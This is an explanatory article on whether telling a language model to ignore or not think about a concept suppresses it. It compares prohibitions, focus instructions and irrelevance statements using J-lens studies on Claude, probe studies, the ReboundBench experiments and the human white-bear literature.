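# Whether telling a language model to ignore a topic suppresses it

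## What it means to suppress a concept with an instruction

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People steer these models with instructions in ordinary language, many of which are about what to leave out. A shop may tell its customer-service assistant not to discuss a competitor. A student who pastes in a long document may add that the second chapter doesn't matter for the question. Both want to suppress a topic, which means making it play a smaller part in what the model does. But both have to mention the topic to do this, so it is not obvious whether the instruction lowers or raises the model's engagement with it.

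In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) had several of Anthropic's Claude models copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while the prompt dealt in different ways with an unrelated concept, such as citrus fruit. Here are five versions of the task that illustrate the possibilities.

| Version | What the prompt adds to the copying task |
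|---|---|
| No-mention baseline | Nothing |
| Bare mention | "Citrus fruits grow in warm countries." |
| Focus instruction | "Concentrate on citrus fruits while you write." |
| Prohibition | "Whatever you do, do not think about citrus fruits." |
| Irrelevance statement | "Citrus fruits are irrelevant to this task." |

The last three rows are based on wordings from the experiment. The sentence about warm countries is an example of a sentence that mentions the concept without giving an instruction. Each row represents a group of prompts. Gurnee and colleagues tried five to eight phrasings of each kind of added text because the results varied with the phrasing.

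A prohibition can target the text a model writes, as in "Do not mention citrus fruits", or what happens inside the model while it writes, as in "Do not think about citrus fruits". In the copying task, the first instruction would be redundant, since a model that copies correctly never writes about fruit anyway.

### From the prompt to the next word

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, it splits "crookedly" into several tokens, including "ook" and "edly". It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to the vector at each token position, and this running vector is called the residual stream. At the start of the stack, the vector encodes little more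 than the token's identity. By the end, it contains the information the model needs to predict the next token.

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, a layer computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, then copies in information from those with high weights. When the model reaches "ook" in the painting sentence, the words "citrus fruits", many tokens back in the instruction, can affect that position only through attention.

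At the final layer the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_{\text{final}}))$$

Here $h_{\text{final}}$ is the residual stream after the last layer, and norm is a rescaling step. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

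A programmer can block a word from the output by setting its probability to zero at the last step, but an instruction is just more text, and the model has to process all of it. An instruction that begins "Whatever you do, do not think about" has to name the topic it forbids, and no step in this sequence removes that name before the layers process it. The forbidden word therefore enters the network with the same tokens and starting vectors as a requested word would. Any difference between a prohibition and a focus instruction has to come from what attention and the later layers do with the word.

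An instruction can describe a concept instead of naming it. Some prompts in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) forbade any allusion to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". But the description has to be specific enough to identify the polar bear, or the instruction doesn't specify what to avoid.

In 2020, Ettinger and, separately, Kassner and Schütze found that early language models such as Google's BERT, which filled gaps in sentences, treated negated statements much like affirmative ones. For example, "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" drew similar completions. Ramnauth and Scassellati cite those results as a reason to expect that excluding a concept still activates its associations, but they distinguish negation, which changes whether a sentence is true, from suppression, which tells a model to leave something out.

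Newer models can act on a "not", which those early results would not have suggested. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower and asked for a country that the sentence was *not* describing. They kept only 63 such items on which the model reliably avoided the implied answer, so the experiment doesn't measure its overall success rate. They then removed the direction for the implied answer, here "France", from the activations in the early-middle layers. The model failed to avoid that answer about five times as often, while its ability to name France when asked hardly changed. At least in this task, the model uses a representation of the excluded concept to exclude it.

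### Representation and expression

That last result relies on a distinction central to the whole subject, between expression and representation. A concept is expressed when it appears in the text the model writes, and represented when it is present in the model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it runs, whether or not it appears in the text. Ramnauth and Scassellati give the example of a model that has to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. It may never write "knife" but still drift towards cutting boards and chopping.

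Expression is easier to measure than representation, because one can search the output for the word and its synonyms. The cutting boards are a case where the result of such a search is unclear. The copying task avoids this problem because the output is the same painting sentence in all five versions, so any difference between them must be in representation. Both expression and representation can vary in a task like "Describe an arctic environment", which Ramnauth and Scassellati used with the added line "Do not mention white bear".

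To measure representation, researchers need some way of finding a concept in a vector of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to do this from examples. Ramnauth and Scassellati collected prompts that evoke a concept ("A polar bear stood near the ice shelf") and matched prompts that do not ("The seal rested beside the frozen shoreline"), ran a model on both, and fitted for each concept $c$ a set of weights $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ so that

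$$f_c(h) = \sigma(w_c^\top h + b_c)$$

comes out near 1 for activations $h$ from the first kind and near 0 for the second. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers can then apply the fitted probe to activations from a prompt with a prohibition in it and see how high it reads. A high reading means that information about the bear is recoverable. It does not follow that the model is using that information for anything, a limit which Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge.

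Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for each concept without training a classifier. They recorded the residual stream just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about" a given concept, then subtracted the average of the same recordings for 100 other concepts. The resulting concept vector is a direction in activation space that represents what distinguishes this concept from concepts in general. The more an activation points in that direction, the more strongly it represents the concept.

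For the copying task they used a different tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It estimates how, on average over a thousand text samples, a small change in an activation would alter the model's chances of producing each word, now or later. For a single activation, it gives a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. Under the focus instruction, at the token "ook" in "crookedly", the top word over a range of layers was "orange". "Lemon", "fruit", "thoughts" and "imagine" also appeared. In the last few layers, these words gave way to "edly", the text the model was about to write. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic describes the model as having such a word "on its mind". This is a figure of speech for a pattern in the activations, but it conveys that the word can be present without the model writing it.

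### Compared with what?

Suppose an instrument gives a reading for citrus fruit when the prompt includes an irrelevance statement. We can call that reading high or low only by comparing it with the reading from another version of the prompt. The three obvious versions to compare are one with no mention of citrus fruit, one with a bare mention, and one with an instruction to focus on it.

The results of the copying task show how much hangs on the choice. Gurnee and colleagues counted the share of trials in which the target concept reached the top of the J-lens list at any layer and any position in the copied text. With no mention, the share was about zero. A bare mention put the concept there on most trials, and the focus instruction added only modestly to that. The irrelevance statement landed in between, well above zero and well below the bare mention (the prohibition, by contrast, came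 out at roughly the bare-mention rate). Writing $r$ for these shares, the order was

$$r_{\text{no mention}} < r_{\text{irrelevance}} < r_{\text{bare mention}} < r_{\text{focus}}$$

The irrelevance statement primed the concept of citrus fruit compared with no instruction, which would have left the concept absent, but suppressed it compared with a bare mention. Both descriptions are correct, and Gurnee and colleagues give both. In their main text, they compare the statement with no instruction and liken what is left of the concept to the "white bear" effect in people. In an appendix, they add the bare mention and treat the same condition as evidence that the model can weaken a concept.

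The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to add an instruction to ignore a topic that would otherwise never come up should compare it with no mention of the topic. If the topic is already in the prompt, for example in a document the model has to read, the fair comparison is with a bare mention. In both cases, showing that the model dwells on the topic less than it would if told to focus on it is weak evidence of suppression, since few people would expect the two instructions to have the same effect.

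The claim that prohibitions backfire also needs care, because it can mean two things. A weak white-bear effect occurs when a prohibition leaves the concept more present than if nobody had named it. A strong white-bear effect occurs when a prohibition leaves the concept more present than a bare mention does. The weak effect is unsurprising in a transformer, because the prohibition puts the word into the input and the baseline does not. The strong effect would be surprising, because it would mean that the "do not" itself adds to the concept's presence, beyond the effect of naming it.

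Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for something close to the strong effect by testing whether their probes read higher under a prohibition than under a mention. Readings were usually highest under a mention, somewhat lower under a prohibition, and far lower than both with no mention. However, their mention prompt, "Include white bear in the description", was a request to write about the bear, so the results don't show how a prohibition would compare with a sentence that merely names the animal.

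### White bears in people

The problem of not thinking about a white bear comes from Dostoyevsky's *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions* (1863), according to Harvard University's *Thought Suppression* page. The psychologist Daniel Wegner tested it in *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (Wegner, Schneider, Carter and colleagues, 1987). Participants spoke their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and rang a bell whenever they failed. They kept failing, and people in this situation tend to mention the bear about once a minute. When the experimenters then told the same participants to think about the bear for another five minutes, the participants produced more white-bear thoughts than a group told to think about it from the start.

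Psychologists distinguish two effects of suppressing a thought. An immediate enhancement effect occurs if people have the thought more often while suppressing it than other people do while concentrating on it. The rebound effect occurs after they stop suppressing it.

Wegner's ironic process theory explains why trying to suppress a thought can bring it to mind. *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (2009) describes a conscious, effortful search for something else to think about, and an unconscious monitor that keeps checking whether the unwanted thought has returned. To check for thoughts of white bears, for example, the monitor has to stay sensitive to white bears. This does little harm while the search for distractions works well. But mental load, such as memorising a number or working to a deadline, disrupts the search while the monitor keeps running, and the unwanted thought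 returns. In one experiment, people doing a word-association task under time pressure blurted out a word more often when they were trying to suppress it than when they were concentrating on it. Wegner adds that ironic effects are often small and that producing them in the laboratory often requires artificial mental load.

The rebound has a different explanation. People trying not to think about the bear look around for distractions, such as a computer on the desk, and each distraction becomes linked with the bear in memory. Seeing the computer later reminds them of the bear.

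How well has this held up? Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001), in *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, a meta-analysis that shares its main title with the original experiment, found a small to moderate rebound. It found no enhancement during suppression; people had fewer of the unwanted thoughts than those who were concentrating on them. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, suspected that mental load was the missing ingredient and split 31 studies accordingly. They report differences in units of standard deviation, with positive numbers for more of the unwanted thought among suppressors than among concentrators:

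| When the thought was measured | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, under load | +0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| Afterwards (rebound), all studies | +0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 |

By this standard, suppression works rather well without load but backfires modestly with it. The evidence for the rebound is weaker than its reputation suggests. Wang and colleagues could no longer distinguish the rebound from zero after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, although they caution that the correction is unreliable when studies vary this much. PsyPost's *Rethinking thought suppression* describes a training study in which people practised suppressing thoughts about negative events and showed no rebound.

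All three figures come from comparing people who were suppressing a thought with people who were concentrating on it, because Wang and colleagues left out studies whose only control group could think freely. The equivalent in the copying task is a comparison with a focus instruction. The −1.38 therefore does not show that suppression makes a thought less frequent than if nobody had mentioned it. Part of the +0.34 may not be due to suppression, since load also makes people lose a thought they are trying to concentrate on.

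When a model copies a sentence with a prohibition still in its prompt, the closer human parallel is the effect during suppression, since a rebound would require a later message lifting the ban. The parallel is loose because the human explanation depends on effort running short, and none of the five prompts obviously imposes anything like that on a transformer. Models have one advantage as experimental subjects, because the experimenter can delete the prohibition and run the prompt again to get a baseline with no mention of the topic. This isn't possible with people, who must be told about white bears before they can ring a bell each time they think of one.

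## The view that forbidding a concept brings it to mind

People who write prompts often suspect that forbidding a topic makes a model more likely to write about it, because the model has to process the forbidden word in order to obey an instruction such as "do not mention sheep".

The argument has some force even without the analogy to people and white bears. Once a word has appeared in a document, it is much more likely to appear again, and a model that learns to predict text learns this too. So mentioning "sheep" in a prohibition makes the word more likely, while the instruction to avoid it should make it less likely. If the instruction has the weaker effect, the prohibition backfires. People also mostly forbid words that fit the topic, which are already likely to appear.

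*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure this. It uses the psychologists' term "ironic rebound" for any case where a prohibition makes the forbidden word more probable. The term is slightly misleading because these prompts keep the prohibition in place throughout, so the closer human parallel is the immediate enhancement effect.

### ReboundBench

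Mann and colleagues built ReboundBench, a dataset of about 5,000 prompts made from a template. Each prompt has a topic, a prohibition and then a stretch of other text, which they call a distractor. For example, one prompt contains a request to write about farm animals, then "Do not mention sheep", then the distractor "Cows and pigs are often raised for food."

The distractor is meant to stand in for the mental load in the human experiments. Its length varies from 0 to 1,024 tokens, and it comes in three kinds. A semantic distractor is coherent text on the topic that avoids the forbidden word, like the sentence about cows and pigs. A syntactic distractor is grammatical filler with little content. A repetition distractor restates the surrounding context, also without the forbidden word. In a prompt about a trip to Paris that forbids mentioning the Eiffel Tower, the repetition includes "Paris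 is a place many tourists visit."

The model doesn't write anything in this experiment. At the end of the distractor, Mann and colleagues read off the probability that the model assigns to the forbidden word as the very next token. They restricted the dataset to common nouns that form a single token, so that there is only one probability to read. They then compared that probability with its average after the longest distractors:

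$$\Delta s(\ell) = \log_2 p(X \mid \ell) - \mu_{\text{base}}$$

Here $X$ is the forbidden word, $\ell$ is the length of the distractor as a percentile from 0 to 1, and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the mean of $\log_2 p(X)$ over the longest 5% of distractors. The score is in bits, and each bit is a doubling of probability, so a score of 3 means that the word is eight times as probable as it is after the longest distractors. Mann and colleagues count any positive score as rebound. They reason that after so much intervening text the instruction no longer has an effect, so the word has its natural probability.

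### How much rebound they found

The nine models range from OpenAI's GPT-2 Small (2019) to its GPT-OSS-20B (2025). Five are base models, trained only to continue text, and the other four were further trained to follow instructions. The table gives each model's total rebound, which is the area under the curve of $\Delta s$ with negative stretches counted as zero. Since $\ell$ runs from 0 to 1, this is an average in bits.

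| Model | Trained to follow instructions | Semantic | Syntactic | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | No | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| LFM2-350M | Yes | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-410M | No | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Bloom-560M | No | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| OPT-2.7B | No | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Yes | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | No | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
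| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Mann and colleagues conclude that semantic distractors trigger the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest. The average rebound was about 2.7 bits with semantic distractors, 2.2 with syntactic ones and 1.5 with repetition, but only four of the nine models show that order. Bloom-560M had as much rebound with repetition as with semantic text, and three models had more with syntactic filler than with semantic text.

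The rebound also faded fast, dropping to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the distractors in every model except GPT-OSS-20B. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract of the 2025 preprint, in which Mann and colleagues wrote that rebound "intensifies with longer or semantic distractors", especially since $\Delta s$ is defined so that it must average zero at the longest distractors. The abstract of the later conference version of *Don't Think of the White Bear* omits the claim about length but keeps the findings about semantic text and repetition.

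If the effect shrinks as the distractor grows, the analogy with people gets weaker. Suppression worked well in the human studies until the experimenters added mental load, whereas the forbidden word was most probable in these models when almost nothing came between the prohibition and the measurement.

Size doesn't explain the differences between models. GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-OSS-20B have about the same number of parameters, but GPT-NeoX-20B shows some of the largest rebound in the table and GPT-OSS-20B shows almost none. With repetition, the forbidden word was less probable in GPT-OSS-20B soon after the prohibition than much later, which is the effect a prohibition is meant to have. Mann and colleagues don't know why this model is different, but they suggest the cause may be its fine-tuning, which they think used more synthetic data, or some feature of its architecture.

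In a second experiment, Mann and colleagues measured what they call polarity discrimination. For each concept, they compared the probability of a neutral continuation with that of a negative one. The gap was widest in Llama-3-8B-Instruct (11.3 bits) and Bloom-560M (10.1 bits), and much narrower in Qwen3-14B (6.5 bits) and GPT-NeoX-20B (5.7 bits). Rebound tended to last longer in models with a wider gap, with a correlation of about 0.44. Mann and colleagues suggest that a finer-grained representation of a concept may make it harder for a model to suppress.

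A cautious statistician might not put much weight on such a correlation, because its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.85 if each model counts as one data point. The test also measures sensitivity to tone, which is a different ability from obeying an instruction not to do something.

### Heads that raise the forbidden word

Mann and colleagues then looked for the parts of a model responsible for the effect. Each layer splits its attention computation among attention heads, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct has over 1,000 heads across 32 layers. The researchers disabled heads individually and recorded how the forbidden word's score changed. If the score fell when a head was disabled, that head had been raising it.

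Most heads made almost no difference. A few shifted the score by up to 4 points in either direction, enough to change the word's odds by a factor of about 55. About 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total rebound. On average, layers 0 to 7 pushed the forbidden word down, layers 8 to 16 contained strong effects in both directions, and layers from 20 onwards did little. Mann and colleagues describe this as early suppression that some middle-layer heads partly reverse. The split between early and middle layers isn't quite that clear, since the strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13, close to the strongest amplifying ones in layers 12 to 17. Overall, slightly more heads suppressed the word (29.7%) than amplified it (26.7%).

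This is good evidence that particular heads raise the word's probability while a prohibition is in the prompt, but it doesn't show that the prohibition is the reason. A head that copies any recently mentioned noun would also look like an amplifier in this experiment, and it would raise the word's probability after "Sheep are farm animals" too. Disabling the same heads on a prompt that merely mentions the word would show whether the prohibition matters, but Mann and colleagues don't report doing this.

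### Does this show that the prohibition backfires?

The same difficulty affects the main result. The longest distractors put a thousand tokens between the measurement and both the words "do not" and the word "sheep". A model that tends to repeat recent words would give "sheep" a higher probability just after any mention of sheep than much later, so the score would be positive even without a prohibition.

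Some of the extra rebound after semantic distractors may just be the model staying on topic. A sentence about cows and pigs makes "sheep" a likely next animal even if the model was never told to avoid it.

Mann and colleagues did define a measure that would deal with much of this:

$$S(L) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(X \mid c_{\text{neu}}(L)) - \log p(X \mid c_{\text{sup}}(L))\right]$$

In this formula, $c_{\text{sup}}(L)$ is a prompt with the prohibition and a distractor of length $L$, and $c_{\text{neu}}(L)$ is the matching prompt without the prohibition. A negative $S$ means that adding the prohibition made the word more probable. Because the template names the word only in the prohibition, the neutral prompt doesn't mention it, so a negative $S$ would demonstrate the weak white-bear effect. However, the paper reports no values of $S$. All its rebound figures use $\Delta s$, which compares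 a prohibition with the same kind of prohibition further back in the prompt.

So the experiment doesn't isolate the weak effect, although other evidence makes that effect plausible. In the copying task with Claude, for example, the concept was almost absent until the prompt named it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of single forbidden words, found that naming the word had raised its probability in just over a quarter of failures. ReboundBench can't test the strong effect at all, because it has no bare mention to compare with. It also has no irrelevance statement, so we can't tell from it whether "sheep are irrelevant here" would have worked better than "do not mention sheep".

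When researchers have compared a prohibition with some kind of mention, the prohibition has mostly not made the concept more present than the mention did. In the copying task, the two had about the same effect. Ramnauth and Scassellati say that their experiments did not consistently show a stronger effect from prohibition. In some cases, individual attention heads or intermediate layers did respond more to a prohibition than to a direct mention, and they conjecture that longer or more demanding tasks might bring out more of this.

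It is also unclear whether all nine models could have been expected to obey. A base model treats a prompt as the beginning of a document and continues it. In a story, a character saying "don't mention the sheep" is a fairly good sign that sheep are about to come up, so a base model that raises the probability of "sheep" may be predicting the text correctly rather than failing to follow an instruction.

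But this can't explain every result in the table. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B were both trained to follow instructions, and both show clear rebound by this measure. Only GPT-OSS-20B shows rebound near zero, and one exception isn't enough to show that better training removes the effect. It is also unclear how much a raised probability matters in practice. A word that starts at one in a million can become ten times as probable and still almost never appear. Mann and colleagues acknowledge that probabilities may not capture what happens when models write complete responses.

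### What developers advise

The advice AI companies give their customers seems, at first, to be independent support for the view. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends, "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do". It suggests asking for flowing prose paragraphs instead of writing "Do not use markdown in your response". Anthropic's page about Claude Opus 5 adds that positive examples of a communication style "tend to be more effective than instructions about what not to do". OpenAI's help pages similarly advise, "Instead of just saying what not to do, say what to do instead".

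The companies give no data for these recommendations, such as a test comparing a prohibition with its positive rewrite on the same task. Their advice still carries some weight because they presumably see a great many prompts. But they don't attribute the advantage of positive instructions to priming. A simpler explanation is that a positive instruction carries more information. A request for prose paragraphs tells the model which format to use, while "Do not use markdown" only rules one out.

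OpenAI's own example fits that explanation better than the white bear one. The weaker prompt for a customer-service agent contains the line "DO NOT ASK USERNAME OR PASSWORD". The improved prompt still names usernames and passwords and rules out asking for them, but it also tells the model to refer the customer to a help article instead. If naming the forbidden thing were the main problem, a good rewrite would have left those words out.

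Elsewhere the companies use prohibitions freely. The prompt for reducing stock phrases in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the words to avoid, including "delve", "foster" and "leverage". Anthropic's guide has a sample prompt containing "DO NOT use ordered lists", a few lines after the advice to phrase instructions positively. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends keeping words like "NEVER" for rules that have no exceptions, such as safety rules, and using decision rules for matters of judgement. This would be odd advice if prohibitions tended to produce what they forbid, since safety rules are the ones companies most need models to follow.

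Some of the problems that developers describe are the opposite of rebound, with the model obeying a prohibition too broadly. Anthropic warns that its sample prompt against heavy formatting can strip out structure that the content needs when used on Claude Fable 5.1, which formats less to begin with. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* says that "Do not infer" can make the model so cautious that it fails at basic arithmetic or logic. Google recommends instead telling the model to reason from the supplied text and to use no outside information.

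*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a similar reason for a change to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The old system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, told the model never to write long comments in code. The new one includes the instruction "Write code that reads like the surrounding code". The old rule was wrong for some users and some complicated files, and it could conflict with other instructions. Anthropic removed over 80% of the old prompt with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but the cut covered many kinds of instruction, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of negative wording.

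The advice closest to the white-bear idea concerns examples. According to Google's *Prompt design strategies*, showing a model a pattern to follow works better than showing it one to avoid. Google's example of the mistake is a prompt that forbids ending haikus with a question but includes a haiku that ends with one, which gives the model an unwanted example to copy. Anthropic likewise notes that removing markdown from a prompt can reduce the markdown in the reply. Both observations suggest that models copy what is in the prompt, which is a reason to leave out bad examples, but neither shows that the word "don't" increases the copying.

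Google Cloud warns that Gemini 3 may drop a negative constraint that appears too early in a complex request, and recommends putting such constraints at the end. This seems to conflict with the rebound results of Mann and colleagues, who found the forbidden word most probable immediately after the prohibition. That would make the end of the prompt the worst place for the prohibition. Both can be right, because a model may give a word a higher probability at the next token and still leave it out of the answer. A developer who cares about the answer has more reason to follow Google's advice, at least until someone tests both placements on complete responses.

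## The view that calling a concept irrelevant lowers it

The sentence "Citrus fruits are irrelevant to this task" gives the model information about the task without forbidding anything. Naming the fruit should still activate the concept, as any mention would, but a model that is good at picking out what a task needs might then represent it more weakly.

The best evidence for this view comes from the copying task that Gurnee and colleagues gave to Claude. Among the wordings that named a concept, only calling the concept irrelevant left it clearly weaker than a bare mention did. How strongly this result supports the view depends on what the J-lens measures.

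### From an activation to a list of words

The simplest way to read an activation from the middle of a model is to skip the remaining layers and multiply the residual stream by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as though it had come from the last layer. This method, called the logit lens, shows which words the model would predict if the later layers changed nothing. But those layers do change things, including how the model encodes information, so the logit lens often produces gibberish in the earlier layers.

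The J-lens corrects for this by estimating what the later layers do on average. When the model reads a passage of text, $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. If we change one of the numbers in $h_{\ell,t}$ very slightly, all the numbers in $h_{\text{final},t'}$ may change a little. The Jacobian matrix $\partial h_{\text{final},t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$ contains the rate at which each number in $h_{\text{final},t'}$ changes with each number in $h_{\ell,t}$. Multiplying this matrix by a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ gives the approximate change in $h_{\text{final},t'}$.

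A Jacobian from a single passage mixes up two things: the words that an activation generally makes more likely, and the use that the model happens to be making of it in that passage. In a list of opposites, for example, an activation that represents "hot" may push the model towards "cold". Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the general tendency, so they averaged over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each, and over positions within each passage:

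$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\, t' \geq t,\, \text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Effects peculiar to one kind of passage, like the push from "hot" towards "cold", should mostly wash out. What remains is a single fixed matrix for each layer. To read an activation, we multiply it by $J_\ell$, which estimates what it contributes to the end of the network, and then apply the model's usual last step:

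$$q = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell \, h_{\ell,t})\big)$$

Here $q$ holds a score for every token in the vocabulary. The ranked list sorts the tokens by score, starting with the one that the activation most disposes the model to say. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the formula would reduce to the logit lens.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" overtook it at layer 25. "Spiders" would be an odd next word after "has", but the model needs the concept to predict what comes next.

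The J-lens is correspondingly bad at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues found it worse than both the logit lens and a third method, the tuned lens, which learns to match the model's final output. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports as its main result that the J-lens lost at all 11 layers at recovering GPT-2's next token. That result is therefore not much of an objection to using the J-lens for concepts that the model holds without writing them.

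The lists are more informative in some layers of the network than in others. In roughly the first third of the layers they are mostly noise, and in the last few they switch to the token the model is about to write. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers in between the workspace, after a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once.

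### The J-space

Every token has a J-lens vector, which is the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$. The more an activation points along the vector for "orange", the higher "orange" tends to rank.

There are more of these vectors than there are dimensions in the residual stream, so it is usually possible to build any activation out of them, and in many different ways. It would therefore mean very little to say that an activation is made of J-lens vectors. The definition of the J-space gets around this by allowing only a few at a time:

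$$h \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \geq 0, \quad |S| \leq k$$

Here the $v_i$ are J-lens vectors, the $a_i$ are their weights, and $S$ is a set of at most $k$ of the vectors. Gurnee and colleagues usually set $k$ to 25 or less. They chose this limit by adding vectors one at a time until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. The J-space component of the activation is the part that the best such sum reproduces.

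This component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it has a large influence on what the model can report. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the J-lens list just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" vector in the activations with an equal amount of the "Rugby" vector, Claude answered "Rugby".

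They then repeated this kind of swap with concept vectors, which they split into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component made up only 6 to 7% of a typical concept vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so on 5%. The J-space also matters for silent reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8, but it answers 6 if "ant" replaces "spider" in its activations.

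If an irrelevance statement lowers a concept's J-lens reading, it probably lowers the part of the representation that the model uses to talk and reason about the concept, while the rest may stay the same. Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar split with a different kind of instruction. They told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, or that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense. The J-lens reading for the name of the imagined property usually rose by several standard deviations, but a probe for the property itself, with the J-space component removed, moved by about one at most. Text that actually had the property moved that probe by three to six standard deviations.

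They didn't run the same check on irrelevance statements. If the result carries over, a model that reads "citrus fruits are irrelevant" would have the concept of citrus fruit less available for use, but an attentive probe might still find it in the activations.

### The four wordings

Gurnee and colleagues ran the comparison on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic's small, medium and large models from the same generation. They used three tasks, the first of which was the category task with citrus fruits and the painting sentence. The arithmetic task was the same except that the prompt contained a calculation, such as 3² − 2. In the line-width task, the model read a passage, and the concept was the number of characters in each line.

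In both the category and arithmetic tasks, the focus instruction came out slightly above bare mention, the prohibition about level with bare mention, the irrelevance statement well below it, and no mention near zero. The gap between the irrelevance statement and bare mention appeared in all three models. These results are averages over the five to eight phrasings of each wording. Gurnee and colleagues chart every phrasing separately, but they give no rates for individual phrasings in these two tasks, and they describe the gaps between wordings with phrases such as "well below mention". This makes it hard to quantify the benefit, or to tell whether the most effective prohibition did better than the least effective irrelevance statement.

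The scoring rule is generous, because a trial counts if the concept tops the list at any layer and position. The painting sentence has about ten tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues generally took readings at 25 layers, so the concept has roughly 250 chances to reach the top. Reaching it once counts as much as staying there throughout. This could make the focus instruction and the bare mention look more alike than they are, since an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruit might keep the concept at the top for longer without raising the score. But the same rule makes the irrelevance result more impressive, because in a trial that didn't count, the concept never reached the top at any of those points, though it may have come second at many of them.

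The J-lens can only identify single tokens, so the target in the arithmetic task was presumably the answer to "3² − 2" and not the expression itself. If so, merely including the expression in the prompt was usually enough for the model to work it out while copying a sentence about a painting, and adding a sentence that called the expression irrelevant often stopped the answer from showing up in the lens.

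In a separate experiment in the same paper, Gurnee and colleagues told the model either to think or not to think about each of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and counted the trials in which the concept reached the top five. It did so on nearly every trial under both instructions, so the prohibition had no apparent effect by this looser standard.

When the prompt prohibited the thought, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the lists on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%. Neither appeared when the prompt asked for the thought. In the base version of the model, before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, the figures under a prohibition were 17% and 30%. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the trained model detects its own failure to suppress the thought, but they acknowledge that the words might be a response to the prohibition itself, regardless of whether the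 model failed. It would help to know whether "damn" also appears after an irrelevance statement, which gives the model no instruction it could fail to follow, but this experiment didn't include one.

### Why counting characters came out differently

The line-width task didn't follow the pattern of the other two under any wording. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it is harder to do and to describe. The model has to keep a running count of characters, and some of the focus instructions were much less direct than others. One asked it to count the characters, and another to "figure out the column number". On Opus 4.5, accuracy ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the phrasing.

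The scoring was also different, which may explain part of the result. Accuracy here means the share of numbers at the top of the list that matched the true width of the line, so it falls when the model miscounts as well as when it stops counting. On a line of 40 characters, the lens showed "forty", but also 39, 41 and 43. A model that had almost stopped counting could score higher than one that was counting hard but getting it slightly wrong, if the one number that surfaced happened to be right.

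Merely mentioning the topic also has less effect in this task, because "line width" doesn't indicate that the line has 40 characters, while "citrus fruits" strongly suggests "orange".

For these reasons, the line-width results are a poor test of whether an instruction suppresses anything. But they do mean that the neat ordering of the wordings is based on two tasks, both of which involve copying a sentence.

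### What this means for writing a prompt

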